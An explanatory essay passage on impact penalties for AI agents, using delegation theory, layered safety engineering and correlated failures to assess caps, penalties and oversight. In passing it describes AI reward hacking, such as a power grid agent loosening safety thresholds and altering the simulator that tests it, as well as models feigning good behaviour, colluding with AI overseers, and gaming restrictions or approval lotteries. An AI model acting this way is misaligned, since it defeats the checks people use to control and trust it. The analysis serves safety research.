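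Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* rejects inaction as a generally safe baseline, stating that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". It makes an exception when Anthropic wants to pause a model or have it stop an action. It calls stopping a "null action" that is rarely harmful, and Anthropic wants Claude to comply and voice any disagreement. The surgical robot is one of the rare cases where stopping is harmful, and a software agent halfway through moving a company's database might be another. The rule is meant to keep people able to correct the model in case training has given it bad values or mistaken beliefs.

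Other passages use different kinds of caution:

- Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. This preserves options, but only against losses that people would regard as harm.
- If a user wants an essay to flow better, Claude should not change its content radically, and if it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should mention them but not necessarily fix them. This is changing little, measured from what the user requested.
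- Claude can follow an unverified instruction to be more careful, but should be wary of one that removes a restriction. This is close to assuming the worst, because obeying a false request for caution usually costs little.
- Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but checking in more than a simple task requires is a fault.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) told the model to consider which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. This combines asking with a mild form of assuming the worst plausible objective. To address mistakes in carrying out a task, the Model Spec recommended controlling side effects and staying within bounds, which is closer to making few changes. In March 2026, OpenAI applied the same idea to agents, which it expects to fill in missing details themselves while carefully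 controlling real-world side effects.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made controlling and communicating side effects a "user-level" principle and gave clearer guidance on authorization, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that it had been a root-level principle and that users can explicitly override user-level ones. Thezvi regretted the change but reported Claude Opus's opinion that it made no practical difference. A user-level rule is sensible for a user's own files but less suitable for effects on other people, who have not agreed to anything and so depend on the separate rules about harm. The new version also explicitly tells models to support human oversight and correction, which preserves people's options rather than the model's.

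In one example of scope from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model proposes a limit of $4,000 and 24 hours before booking a business trip to London, and must not exceed it even if doing so would serve the user's interests. This limit is a cap rather than an impact penalty. In another example, the user has authorized the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but it must still stop because of a matter involving the supplier's bank details. A rule that considered only the amount would allow this payment, since it is within the limit.

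These rules have no numerical weight, and a model may apply them unevenly, as the tractor-driving models did with the appeal to morality. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is looking for training methods to help them do so.

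## How much discretion to leave an agent with different preferences

A spending limit, such as the $4,000 cap on a business trip, can be too tight or too loose. Economists have studied how to set such limits since the 1970s. They call the party that delegates a decision the principal and the party that makes it the agent, which may be an employee, a regulated firm or a computer program. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply these terms to AI. They observe that an agent needs some freedom to use its better knowledge, but that this freedom causes problems when its goals differ from the principal's.

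Delegation theory is a method for finding the best delegation set, the set of actions from which a principal lets an agent choose. An impact penalty restricts the agent, which prevents some harm but also some useful work. The theory quantifies this trade-off and gives the best level of restriction for a given difference in preferences.

### The best cap

In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) credit Bengt Holmström with defining the delegation problem in 1977. Economists usually study the version where a single number describes the action, as Holmström did and as Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano did in 1991.

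Suppose a shop uses a program to order fresh food. The right order for next week, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1 truckloads. The program can forecast demand, so it can compute θ, while the shop considers every value equally likely. If the program orders a, the shop's loss is (a − θ)². The program's objective counts empty shelves but not wasted food, so its own loss is (a − θ − b)², which is lowest when it orders b truckloads too many. We call b the bias. The shop can't pay the program to order less, but it can refuse some orders.

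If b is 0.2 and the shop accepts every order, the program always orders 0.2 too much, and the shop loses 0.2² = 0.040. If the shop ignores the program and always orders half a truckload, its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. So even with no restriction on the program, its knowledge reduces the shop's loss by more than its bias adds.

A cap does better than either. With a cap of c, the program orders what it wants as long as θ is below c − b, and orders c otherwise. The shop's expected loss is

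$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}$$

The first term covers the weeks when the program does what it prefers, and the integral covers the weeks when the cap stops it. The derivative of L with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap for a bias of 0.2 is therefore 0.8, and the expected loss falls to b² − 4b³/3 = 0.0293.

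Amador and Bagwell prove a general condition that gives the same answer more quickly. At the best cap, the capped action must be right on average over the cases where the cap binds. With a cap of 0.8, the program orders 0.8 whenever θ is between 0.6 and 1, and the average θ in that range is 0.8.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best cap | Loss with a fixed order of 0.5 |
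|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.0293 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.0540 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.0747 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.0833 | 0.083 |

The formula holds for biases up to 0.5. With a larger bias, the program's preferred order is more than half a truckload even when the shop needs nothing. The shop then does best by setting the cap at 0.5, and because the program always orders up to that cap, the shop gains nothing from what the program knows.

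The best cap is higher when the program is less biased, because the shop has less overordering to correct. A cap also blocks some large orders that the shop needs, which is worth accepting only if the program would otherwise overorder by a lot. The best cap reduces the loss by 13% when the bias is 0.1 and by 53% when it is 0.4.

The strongest case for partial safeguards is the row for a bias of 0.3. The shop would do better to ignore the program if it had no cap, but using the capped program cuts the loss by about a third compared with ignoring it. A limit can therefore make it worthwhile to use a system that would otherwise do more harm than good.

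### When less bias is not better

The rule that a less biased agent is more valuable assumes that the agent already knows what it needs to know. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who have to find out first, through effort that the principal doesn't share. In the simplest case, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Suppose the president is 80% sure that the first policy is right. A minister who is also 80% sure would expect studying the question to raise his chance of being right by 20 points, so he studies it only if that gain outweighs the effort. A minister who considers the policies equally likely to be right would expect a gain of 50 points, so he is willing to put in more effort.

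If the effort reduces a minister's payoff by 0.3, the minister who agrees with the president doesn't study the question and, by the president's estimate, is wrong one time in five, while the undecided minister studies it and is always right. In the full model, ministers also choose which evidence to collect, and a difference of opinion distorts that choice. The president then does best with a minister who leans the same way but is less certain.

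Ilinov and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Dezső Szalay, in which a principal gets an agent to investigate more by removing the safe option. An impact penalty can have the opposite effect because it makes the safe option relatively more attractive. Suppose an AI system is considering a change that will gain 1 or lose 1 with equal probability. Investigating first lets it avoid the change when the change is bad, so investigating is worth 0.5. With a penalty of 0.6, a good change is worth only 0.4 and investigating is worth 0.2. The system will investigate less and more often do nothing.

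### When a cap is the best kind of restriction

A shop could also accept small and large orders but refuse those in between. Suppose it refuses orders between 0.4 and 0.5 truckloads. When the program would otherwise order 0.42, it now orders 0.4, and when it would otherwise order 0.48, it orders 0.5. If every value of θ is equally likely, these changes cancel out on average but make the orders less accurate, so refusing the middle range increases the shop's loss.

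The gap can help if θ is much more likely to be at the low end of the range. The program then rounds down more often than up, which helps because its orders are too high. Amador and Bagwell's condition implies that, for a bias of 0.2, a small gap starts to help when the probability density of θ halves within about 0.14 truckloads. AI systems may well face situations like this, since occasions that justify a very large action are much rarer than those that justify a small one.

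Alonso and Matouschek (*Optimal delegation*, 2008) give conditions under which the best delegation set is a single interval, and show that they hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. Amador and Bagwell extend such results beyond squared losses. If the agent always wants more than the principal and its bias does not depend on what it knows, a cap is best under broad conditions, mainly that high values of θ are at least as likely as low ones and that the agent's welfare is never more than twice as sharply curved as the principal's.

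Members of the World Trade Organization agree on maximum tariffs, and many charge less than the maximum. In one model of these agreements, each government knows how much political pressure its own industries are exerting, and it charges the maximum only when the pressure is strong. The maximum prevents the worst cases and leaves governments free to respond to ordinary ones. Designers hope an impact penalty will do the same with AI agents.

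### Charging for actions instead of forbidding them

A principal can also require the agent to go through wasteful administrative procedures before taking some actions, a case Amador and Bagwell consider. Economists call this "money burning" because it hurts both sides and benefits nobody. Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov had already studied it for squared losses and a uniform state, the assumptions in the shop example. Amador and Bagwell's broader conditions cover that example too, so even if the shop could impose paperwork on large orders, it would do best with a plain cap of 1 − b and no paperwork.

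Like the paperwork, an impact penalty still lets the agent take a large action if it values the action enough. But the penalty is only a number in the agent's objective, so the principal loses only the useful actions that the penalty deters. Suppose the program loses λ points for each truckload it orders. It then minimizes (a − θ − b)² + λa, so it orders θ + b − λ/2. If λ is 2b, the bias disappears completely and the shop loses nothing, which is much better than the result with a cap.

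The standard model rules this out because it assumes that the principal can't pay the agent. The assumption suits a government that can't legally pay a firm to lower its prices, but AI designers write the agent's rewards. Korinek and Balwit similarly contrast economists, who usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives, with AI designers, who create the agent. Amador and Bagwell find that sufficiently efficient payments improve on a simple tariff cap, and a penalty that imposes no loss on the principal is as efficient as a payment can be.

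However, designers need a penalty only because they don't know the exact bias, which would let them correct the objective. The table shows what happens if the shop assumes a bias of 0.2 and is wrong. The penalty is 0.4 points per truckload, the cap is 0.8 truckloads, and the program never orders a negative amount.

| True bias | No restriction | Penalty | Cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
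| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.147 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.173 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.240 | 0.173 | 0.173 |

If the shop underestimates the bias a little, the penalty works better than the cap. If it underestimates the bias a lot, the cap is safer, because it keeps the expected loss to at most 0.173 while the penalty leaves most of the harm in place. In the earlier example with three plans, designers could make larger errors with a penalty than with a cap, but those errors were in setting the penalty or cap, not in estimating how wrong the objective is.

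For true biases between 0.4 and 0.8, the two restrictions together do better than either one alone. This supports using an impact penalty alongside a firm limit, though the gain would be much smaller if both relied on the same faulty measure. The table also gives a reason for caution about delegating at all, because once the true bias reaches a little under 0.6, a fixed order of half a truckload has a lower loss (0.083) than the two restrictions together.

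### When nobody knows how often each situation will arise

The calculations so far assume that every value of θ is equally likely. In a new environment, the principal may have no idea how often each situation will arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a firm entering a new market under a local manager who likes to build a large business. Headquarters knows the right level of investment is between 0 and 1 but doesn't know how likely each value is. It therefore judges each rule by its expected loss in the worst possible state.

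By this standard, a fixed cap does not help. If b is 0.2 and the cap is 0.8, the average loss with a uniformly distributed state falls from 0.040 to 0.0293, but the worst-case loss is still 0.040. That loss occurs whenever the agent can take its preferred action, and also at θ = 1, where the cap is 0.2 too low.

He and colleagues prove that no other fixed restriction does better. Either the agent's action depends on the state or it doesn't.

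- If the action never changes, it is at least half a unit from the right action in some state, so the worst-case loss is at least 1/4.
- If the action does change, the allowed set contains either an action that is exactly what the agent wants in some state, for a loss of b², or an action so high that the loss is even greater.

The lowest worst-case loss under a fixed rule is therefore min(b², 1/4). Full discretion achieves it when the bias b is below 1/2, and a fixed action of 1/2 achieves it when b is above 1/2.

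The argument for caps depends heavily on the principal knowing roughly which states are common, because a cap improves the average by making the outcome worse in some states and better in others. Designers who add an impact penalty because they can't foresee what the system will encounter often lack that knowledge.

Choosing the restriction at random improves the worst case. In He and colleagues' example, b is 1/2, so the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. The principal instead picks one of two rules at random. With probability 1/3, the agent must take the action 1/4, and with probability 2/3, it may choose any action between 1/2 and 1.

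| State θ | Loss if the action is fixed at 1/4 | Loss if the agent chooses from 1/2 to 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The expected loss is never above 3/16. The fixed action works well in low states, where the interval does poorly, and the interval works well in high states, where the fixed action does poorly.

The best rule of all has three parts. The agent can always take a low default action, which He and colleagues call a₀:

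$$a_0 = b\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\,1-1/b}\right)$$

The principal always forbids the actions just above the default, from a₀ to 2b − a₀. The principal sometimes allows an interval of actions above this gap, and draws both ends of the interval at random. The worst-case loss is a₀². The figures below follow from these formulas.

| Bias b | Worst-case loss, best fixed rule | Worst-case loss, best random rule | Default action | Forbidden gap |
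|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.198 | 0.198–0.202 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.355 | 0.355–0.445 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 | 0.408 | 0.408–0.592 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.488 | 0.488–1.112 |

The gap keeps the agent at the default when little action is needed. If b is 0.5 and the state is 0, the agent prefers the action 0.5. It would choose 0.45 over the default, but the gap excludes 0.45. The lowest action above the gap is 0.592, which is exactly as far from 0.5 as the default is, so the agent gains nothing by switching to it. As the state rises, the agent prefers higher actions, and an action above the gap becomes better for it than the default.

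The random interval discourages exaggeration, because an agent that acts as if the state were higher than it is gets a higher action on average but also a less predictable one. Both the principal and the agent dislike unpredictability, so it works like money burning.

He and colleagues show that the principal can carry out the rule in two stages. The principal first announces the lowest action it might allow above the gap, and the agent either keeps the default or asks for more. If the agent asks, the principal approves with a fixed probability, and approval lets the agent choose any action from the interval. They compare this to the way large companies approve investments in stages, where a project stays at its current size until it clears a hurdle and then gets a much larger budget.

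An operator could use a similar procedure for an AI agent's permissions, with doing nothing as the default. The operator would have to prevent the agent from resubmitting a rejected request, because otherwise the agent could keep asking until it won the lottery.

An impact penalty can imitate the gap but not the lottery. A fixed penalty for any departure from the default makes the agent ignore small improvements and act only when it expects a large one. With b at 0.5, a penalty of 0.034 keeps it from choosing anything between 0.408 and 0.592. But this is still a fixed rule rather than a lottery, and in some states the agent will do exactly what it wants, so the worst-case loss is no lower than before. A penalty proportional to impact doesn't create a gap.

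The random rule is hardly worth using when the bias is small. It lowers the worst-case loss by about 2% for a bias of 0.2, compared with 33% for a bias of 0.5. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the principal's random draws. In the example with two rules, an unlucky draw in state 1 causes a loss of 9/16, more than double the worst case under the best fixed rule. An operator can rely on the average when making thousands of small decisions, but it offers little protection for a single decision about something irreplaceable.

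Another limitation is squared loss, which makes the principal care only about the mean and variance of the action. This simplification makes the problem solvable, but *Random Cap* (2026), which finds a randomly drawn cap optimal in a related model, warns that the entire distribution of actions may matter with other kinds of loss. A very small chance of a catastrophe can account for most of the expected harm while having little effect on the variance of the action.

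### When the size of the bias is unknown

He and colleagues also consider a principal who knows only that the bias is between 0 and an upper limit. They prove that the principal should use the rule for the upper limit, even if the bias varies with the state in an unknown way. If the shop knew only that its program's bias was at most 0.5, it could still guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.166.

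This resembles the engineering practice of designing for the highest plausible load, and it has the same weakness, which is that someone has to know the limit. As the limit approaches 1, the guaranteed loss approaches 1/4, and once the limit reaches 1, the principal can do no better than to fix the action at 1/2 and ignore the agent. The range of θ sets the units, so an agent with a bias of 1 wants to do as much when nothing is needed as the principal would ever want. A misspecified objective could easily produce a bias this large, as with the power grid agent that gained reward by loosening safety thresholds.

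An AI system's bias is also unlikely to be the same in every state. A proxy objective may match its designers' wishes well for ordinary actions but badly for extreme ones. He and colleagues analyse a bias that rises steadily with the state, for example from 0.1 in the lowest state to 0.6 in the highest. If the disagreement in low states is small enough, the best rule has no gap, and the principal always lets the agent choose freely among small actions and draws a random cap on larger ones.

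This fits the idea behind an impact penalty, which leaves small actions almost unrestricted and restrains large ones. But the result holds only if the principal knows how the bias grows with the state. *Random Cap* reports that its solution can fail when the bias varies with the state, and recommends treating it as a benchmark rather than a universal rule.

### Trusting an agent with every decision or with some

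So far the principal has faced one kind of decision, but an operator of a general-purpose AI system may delegate many kinds without knowing in advance what they will be. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should delegate such decisions if she is unsure about both the agent's goals and its knowledge. They consider it unrealistic for AI to assume, as classic models do, that the principal knows the agent's bias.

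They first examine a principal who would rather let the agent decide than decide for herself, whatever the choice turns out to be. They prove that this attitude is rational only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned with her, meaning that if she learned everything about its beliefs and goals, she would have to agree with its ranking of any two actions. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and goals, that both parties maximize expected value, and that the range of possible actions is rich enough.

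The requirement is so strict because a single disagreement is enough to rule out unlimited trust. Suppose the agent prefers one of two actions and the principal, knowing what the agent knows, would prefer the other. If the only decision that arises is a choice between those two, she does worse by delegating.

Trusting the agent with a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify, because its knowledge can make up for its bias. In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can look into another box and rule out one of the three amounts, but he values opening Alice's box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability.

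If Bob shared her values, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to Alice on average. Given the choices he would make with his actual values, it is worth 1.92. His bias therefore loses her slightly more than his knowledge gains her, so she should decide for herself. A slightly smaller bias or slightly better information could reverse this conclusion.

Access to different options, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach, also matters. In another example, Alice can choose among three boxes worth 0.67 on average if she makes the best decision about each. Bob has the same values and knowledge as Alice, but he can reach two more boxes, and his five are worth 1.9 on average. Alice would gain by sending Bob even if he charged a fee of 1.

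An agent that actively opposed Alice would still be worth using if its worst option were better than her best one, but a nearly aligned agent could be disastrous if it had access to terrible options. An impact penalty is meant to keep the agent from taking the terrible options while leaving the rest available. Designers can then trust the agent with some decisions rather than all of them, without having to list which ones are permitted. This works only if the decisions on which the agent's goals differ most from the designers' are also the ones with the highest measured impact.

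Developers might learn by trial and error which decisions they can hand over, though Herrmann and colleagues say this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. In one version of their model, the principal tries delegating, observes the results and gradually settles on the better choice.

### Whose preferences count

In delegation theory, an agent's "bias" is the distance between what it wants and what the principal wants, so it depends on who the principal is. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a social network's recommendation system successfully increases engagement but also increases political polarization. Its owner finds out and changes nothing, so the system is aligned with its owner but not with society.

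The difference affects how tight a restriction should be. Suppose the owner of the food shop prefers to order 0.1 truckloads more than would be best for society, perhaps because someone else pays for disposing of the waste. Without a cap, the program would order 0.2 more than the owner prefers. The owner would set the cap at 0.9, because the orders he considers right run from 0.1 to 1.1. The best cap for society is 0.7, because the program's bias relative to society is 0.3. Society's expected loss is 0.063 with the owner's cap and 0.054 with the best cap.

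An operator that sets the strength of an impact penalty will tend to choose one that suits its own interests. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment generally requires outside intervention, through laws, norms or markets.

### Actions that the principal can't measure

In the standard model, the principal can see which action the agent takes and refuse any outside the allowed set. The shop can count truckloads, but the operator of an AI system may have only a rough measure of impact.

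Suppose the shop records only half of each order, while b is still 0.2 and the cap is still 0.8. The program can then order up to 1.6 truckloads. Even without a cap, it would never order more than 1.2, so the cap has no effect and the loss returns to 0.040. The cap stops working completely once the shop records less than two thirds of each order.

A penalty weakens more gradually than a cap when some of the impact goes unrecorded. If the program loses 0.4 points for each recorded truckload but only half of the truckloads are recorded, it loses 0.2 points for each real one. The penalty then removes only half of the bias, and the loss is 0.010. Caps are therefore safer when designers have underestimated the bias, while penalties are safer when their measure of impact is consistently too low.

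Both calculations also assume that the program doesn't try to influence the records. The standard model doesn't include agents that search for ways around a restriction, and a persistent optimizer might find one.

### Harm that moves somewhere else

The shop's program chooses only one number, but real agents can act in many ways at once. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Stronger incentives on the measured task can therefore make the overall result worse. Restricting one kind of action while leaving another free can have the same effect.

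Suppose the program has two ways of guarding against empty shelves. It can overorder by an amount x, or it can press suppliers to hold back food for the shop by an amount y. Its gain is

$$x + y - \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{xy}{2}$$

Because of the last term, the program gains less from either method if it already relies on the other. Without a penalty, it sets both x and y to 0.67. The table shows the effect of a penalty on overordering alone and of a weaker penalty on both. The last two columns give the total harm if a unit of pressure on suppliers does as much harm as a unit of overordering, and if it does three times as much.

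| Penalty | Overordering x | Pressure on suppliers y | Harm if equally bad | Harm if pressure is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 per unit of overordering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 per unit of either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty on overordering stops it completely, but the program now presses suppliers 50% harder, which a shop that looked only at its orders would miss. If this pressure is more than twice as harmful as overordering, the penalty makes the overall outcome worse. In the earlier video feed example, well-being fell to its minimum with or without the partial penalty, whereas here the partial penalty increases the harm it doesn't cover.

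The third row supports using general impact measures. A weaker penalty on both activities reduces the harm even if the designers don't know which activity is worse. The random auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation are meant to provide this breadth. A broader measure leaves an agent less room to move the harm elsewhere, but it also penalizes more useful work, as the problem with heat and air currents showed. Designers who narrow the measure to make the system more useful therefore need to check what the system does more of, as well as what it has stopped doing.

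## Layered protection and failures that strike several layers at once

An impact penalty doesn't have to stop every harm if something else stops the harms it misses. Engineers call this defence in depth: several protections, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers developed the idea furthest. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels:

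1. conservative design and high-quality construction, to prevent faults;
2. control and monitoring, to detect and correct abnormal operation;
3. safety systems that control the accidents the designers planned for;
4. measures to limit more severe accidents;
5. emergency response outside the plant after radioactive material has escaped.

An impact penalty is closest to the first level, which also includes safety margins. Monitoring an AI system would belong to the second level, and an off-switch to the third.

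The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. The number of slices matters less than whether their holes are in different places. For the same reason, the IAEA calls independence between the layers a key element of this kind of protection. A fire, for example, can start an accident and also destroy the equipment for dealing with it, so designers put duplicate safety systems in separate fire zones.

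### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a system's objective would lead to harm in 20% of cases, and the impact penalty fails to prevent the harm in 10% of those cases. Harm then occurs in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all cases. If the penalty instead fails in 60% of those cases, harm occurs in 12% of all cases, which is six times as often but still less than the 20% without a penalty.

Developers can't tell which figure is right by testing the penalty alone. Suppose they plant a harmful shortcut in many systems, a fifth of which have bad objectives, and the penalty misses it in 10% of all the systems. If the misses are unrelated to the objective, the 2% figure is correct. But if they all occur in systems with bad objectives, the penalty fails in half of those, and harm occurs in 10% of all the systems. Developers therefore need to know how often the penalty fails in systems whose objectives are bad.

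### Failures with a common cause

Duplicate parts protect against a fault in one part, but not against something that affects all of them. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Engineers often allow for such failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures have a common cause that disables every part at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give this formula for a pair of identical parts, either of which is enough to keep the system safe:

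$$P \approx \frac{[(1-\beta)rT]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta rT}{2}$$

P is the average probability that neither part works when needed, r is the rate at which each part fails without anyone noticing, and T is the time between tests. The first term covers the parts failing separately, and the second covers both failing from a common cause.

Suppose a pressure sensor fails once in 100 years on average and engineers test it once a year, so rT is 0.01. The table gives the probability that no sensor works when needed.

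| Number of sensors | No common causes | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 0.0033% | 0.053% |
| Three | 0.000025% | 0.050% |

With a β of 10%, common causes account for about 95% of the risk that remains with two sensors. A third sensor barely helps, because in the model a common cause disables it too.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe a standard checklist that gives values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals. An older checklist gives up to 30% for the worst designs. These figures depend on expert judgement, even for equipment that engineers have used for decades. Judgements about an objective and its penalty would draw on much less experience.

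The same reasoning applies to an objective and a penalty, although they are not identical parts. Suppose, as before, that the objective is wrong in 20% of cases. In some share of those cases, whatever made the objective wrong also disables the penalty. The penalty misses a fixed percentage of the rest.

| Share of wrong objectives with a common cause | Harm if the penalty misses 10% of the rest | Harm if it misses 1% of the rest |
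|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 28% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| 56% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

The fourth row corresponds to the 12% in the earlier example. In that row, making the penalty ten times better at catching the remaining harms hardly changes the result, but halving the share of common causes reduces harm from 12.1% to 7%. Designers with a correlated penalty should therefore reduce the correlation before they refine the penalty.

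### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get independent layers by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. In N-version programming, a system runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases.

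Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Several programmers could easily have made some of the mistakes independently. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so working in different places had not prevented them.

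The experiment used one short program, written by students. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

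In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs were in three programming languages, and the agents used models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language or the coding agent did not remove the correlation.

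Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and the other two members of its group could usually outvote it. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 cases each, because at least two members failed on the same case, which voting could not correct.

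Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote them all. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

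An objective measures success and an impact penalty measures change, so they differ from each other more than two versions of one program do. This is a reason to expect their failures to be less correlated. But designers lose some of that advantage if they build both from the same list of concerns.

### Seven alignment techniques and an impact penalty

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far techniques for making AI safe share their weaknesses. They point out that ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. They considered seven techniques:

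- RLHF, the training on human feedback described earlier;
- a version in which an AI gives the feedback, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger AI on the results;
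- representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

They then judged whether each technique had a non-negligible chance of failing under seven conditions. The second column below counts the techniques they marked as vulnerable, leaving out unclear cases. The last two columns apply the same test to two versions of a value-agnostic impact penalty. Developers include one in the training reward, and separate software applies the other to each action the model proposes.

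| Condition | Vulnerable techniques, out of seven | Penalty in the training reward | Penalty applied by separate software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2 | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| The model learns early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 | vulnerable | less vulnerable |
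| AI systems collude | 3 | not vulnerable | vulnerable if other AIs estimate impact |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in general | 4 | vulnerable | less vulnerable |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | 4 | mostly not vulnerable | mostly not vulnerable |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | 6 | vulnerable | less vulnerable |

A penalty in the training reward shares four of the five weaknesses that Dung and Mai find in RLHF. A model that fakes good behaviour to earn reward can fake low impact too. Separate software can block a harmful action even if the model hasn't learned to limit its impact, but this depends on accurate predictions of what the action will do.

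Overman and Bayati's method is roughly of this kind, but its overseers can be language models, which makes collusion possible. A simpler estimate of impact, such as a count of deleted records, would avoid that risk but would detect fewer harms.

Dung and Mai find that the techniques that reduce performance least, including both kinds of feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but reduce performance more. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because their only shared weakness is poor generalization from training. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

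These are tentative yes-or-no judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, and one likely shared weakness can matter more than five unlikely ones. Their table also contradicts their text in places. For example, it marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write that such systems may be prone to both. The conclusion about the cheapest techniques doesn't depend on these entries.

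### What an objective and its penalty have in common

The same designers usually produce both the objective and the penalty, so they can overlook the same thing in both. In the video feed example, they left community well-being out of the objective because it was hard to measure. If they calculate impact from the same records of clicks and viewing times, the penalty can't reflect well-being either. Drawing auxiliary goals at random doesn't solve this, because the goals are still defined in terms of the designers' description of the world.

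A second common cause is the model of the world that the agent uses to predict results. In the power grid example, the agent could alter the simulator that tested its code. If the penalty also relies on that simulator, a single change can make a dangerous plan look both successful and harmless.

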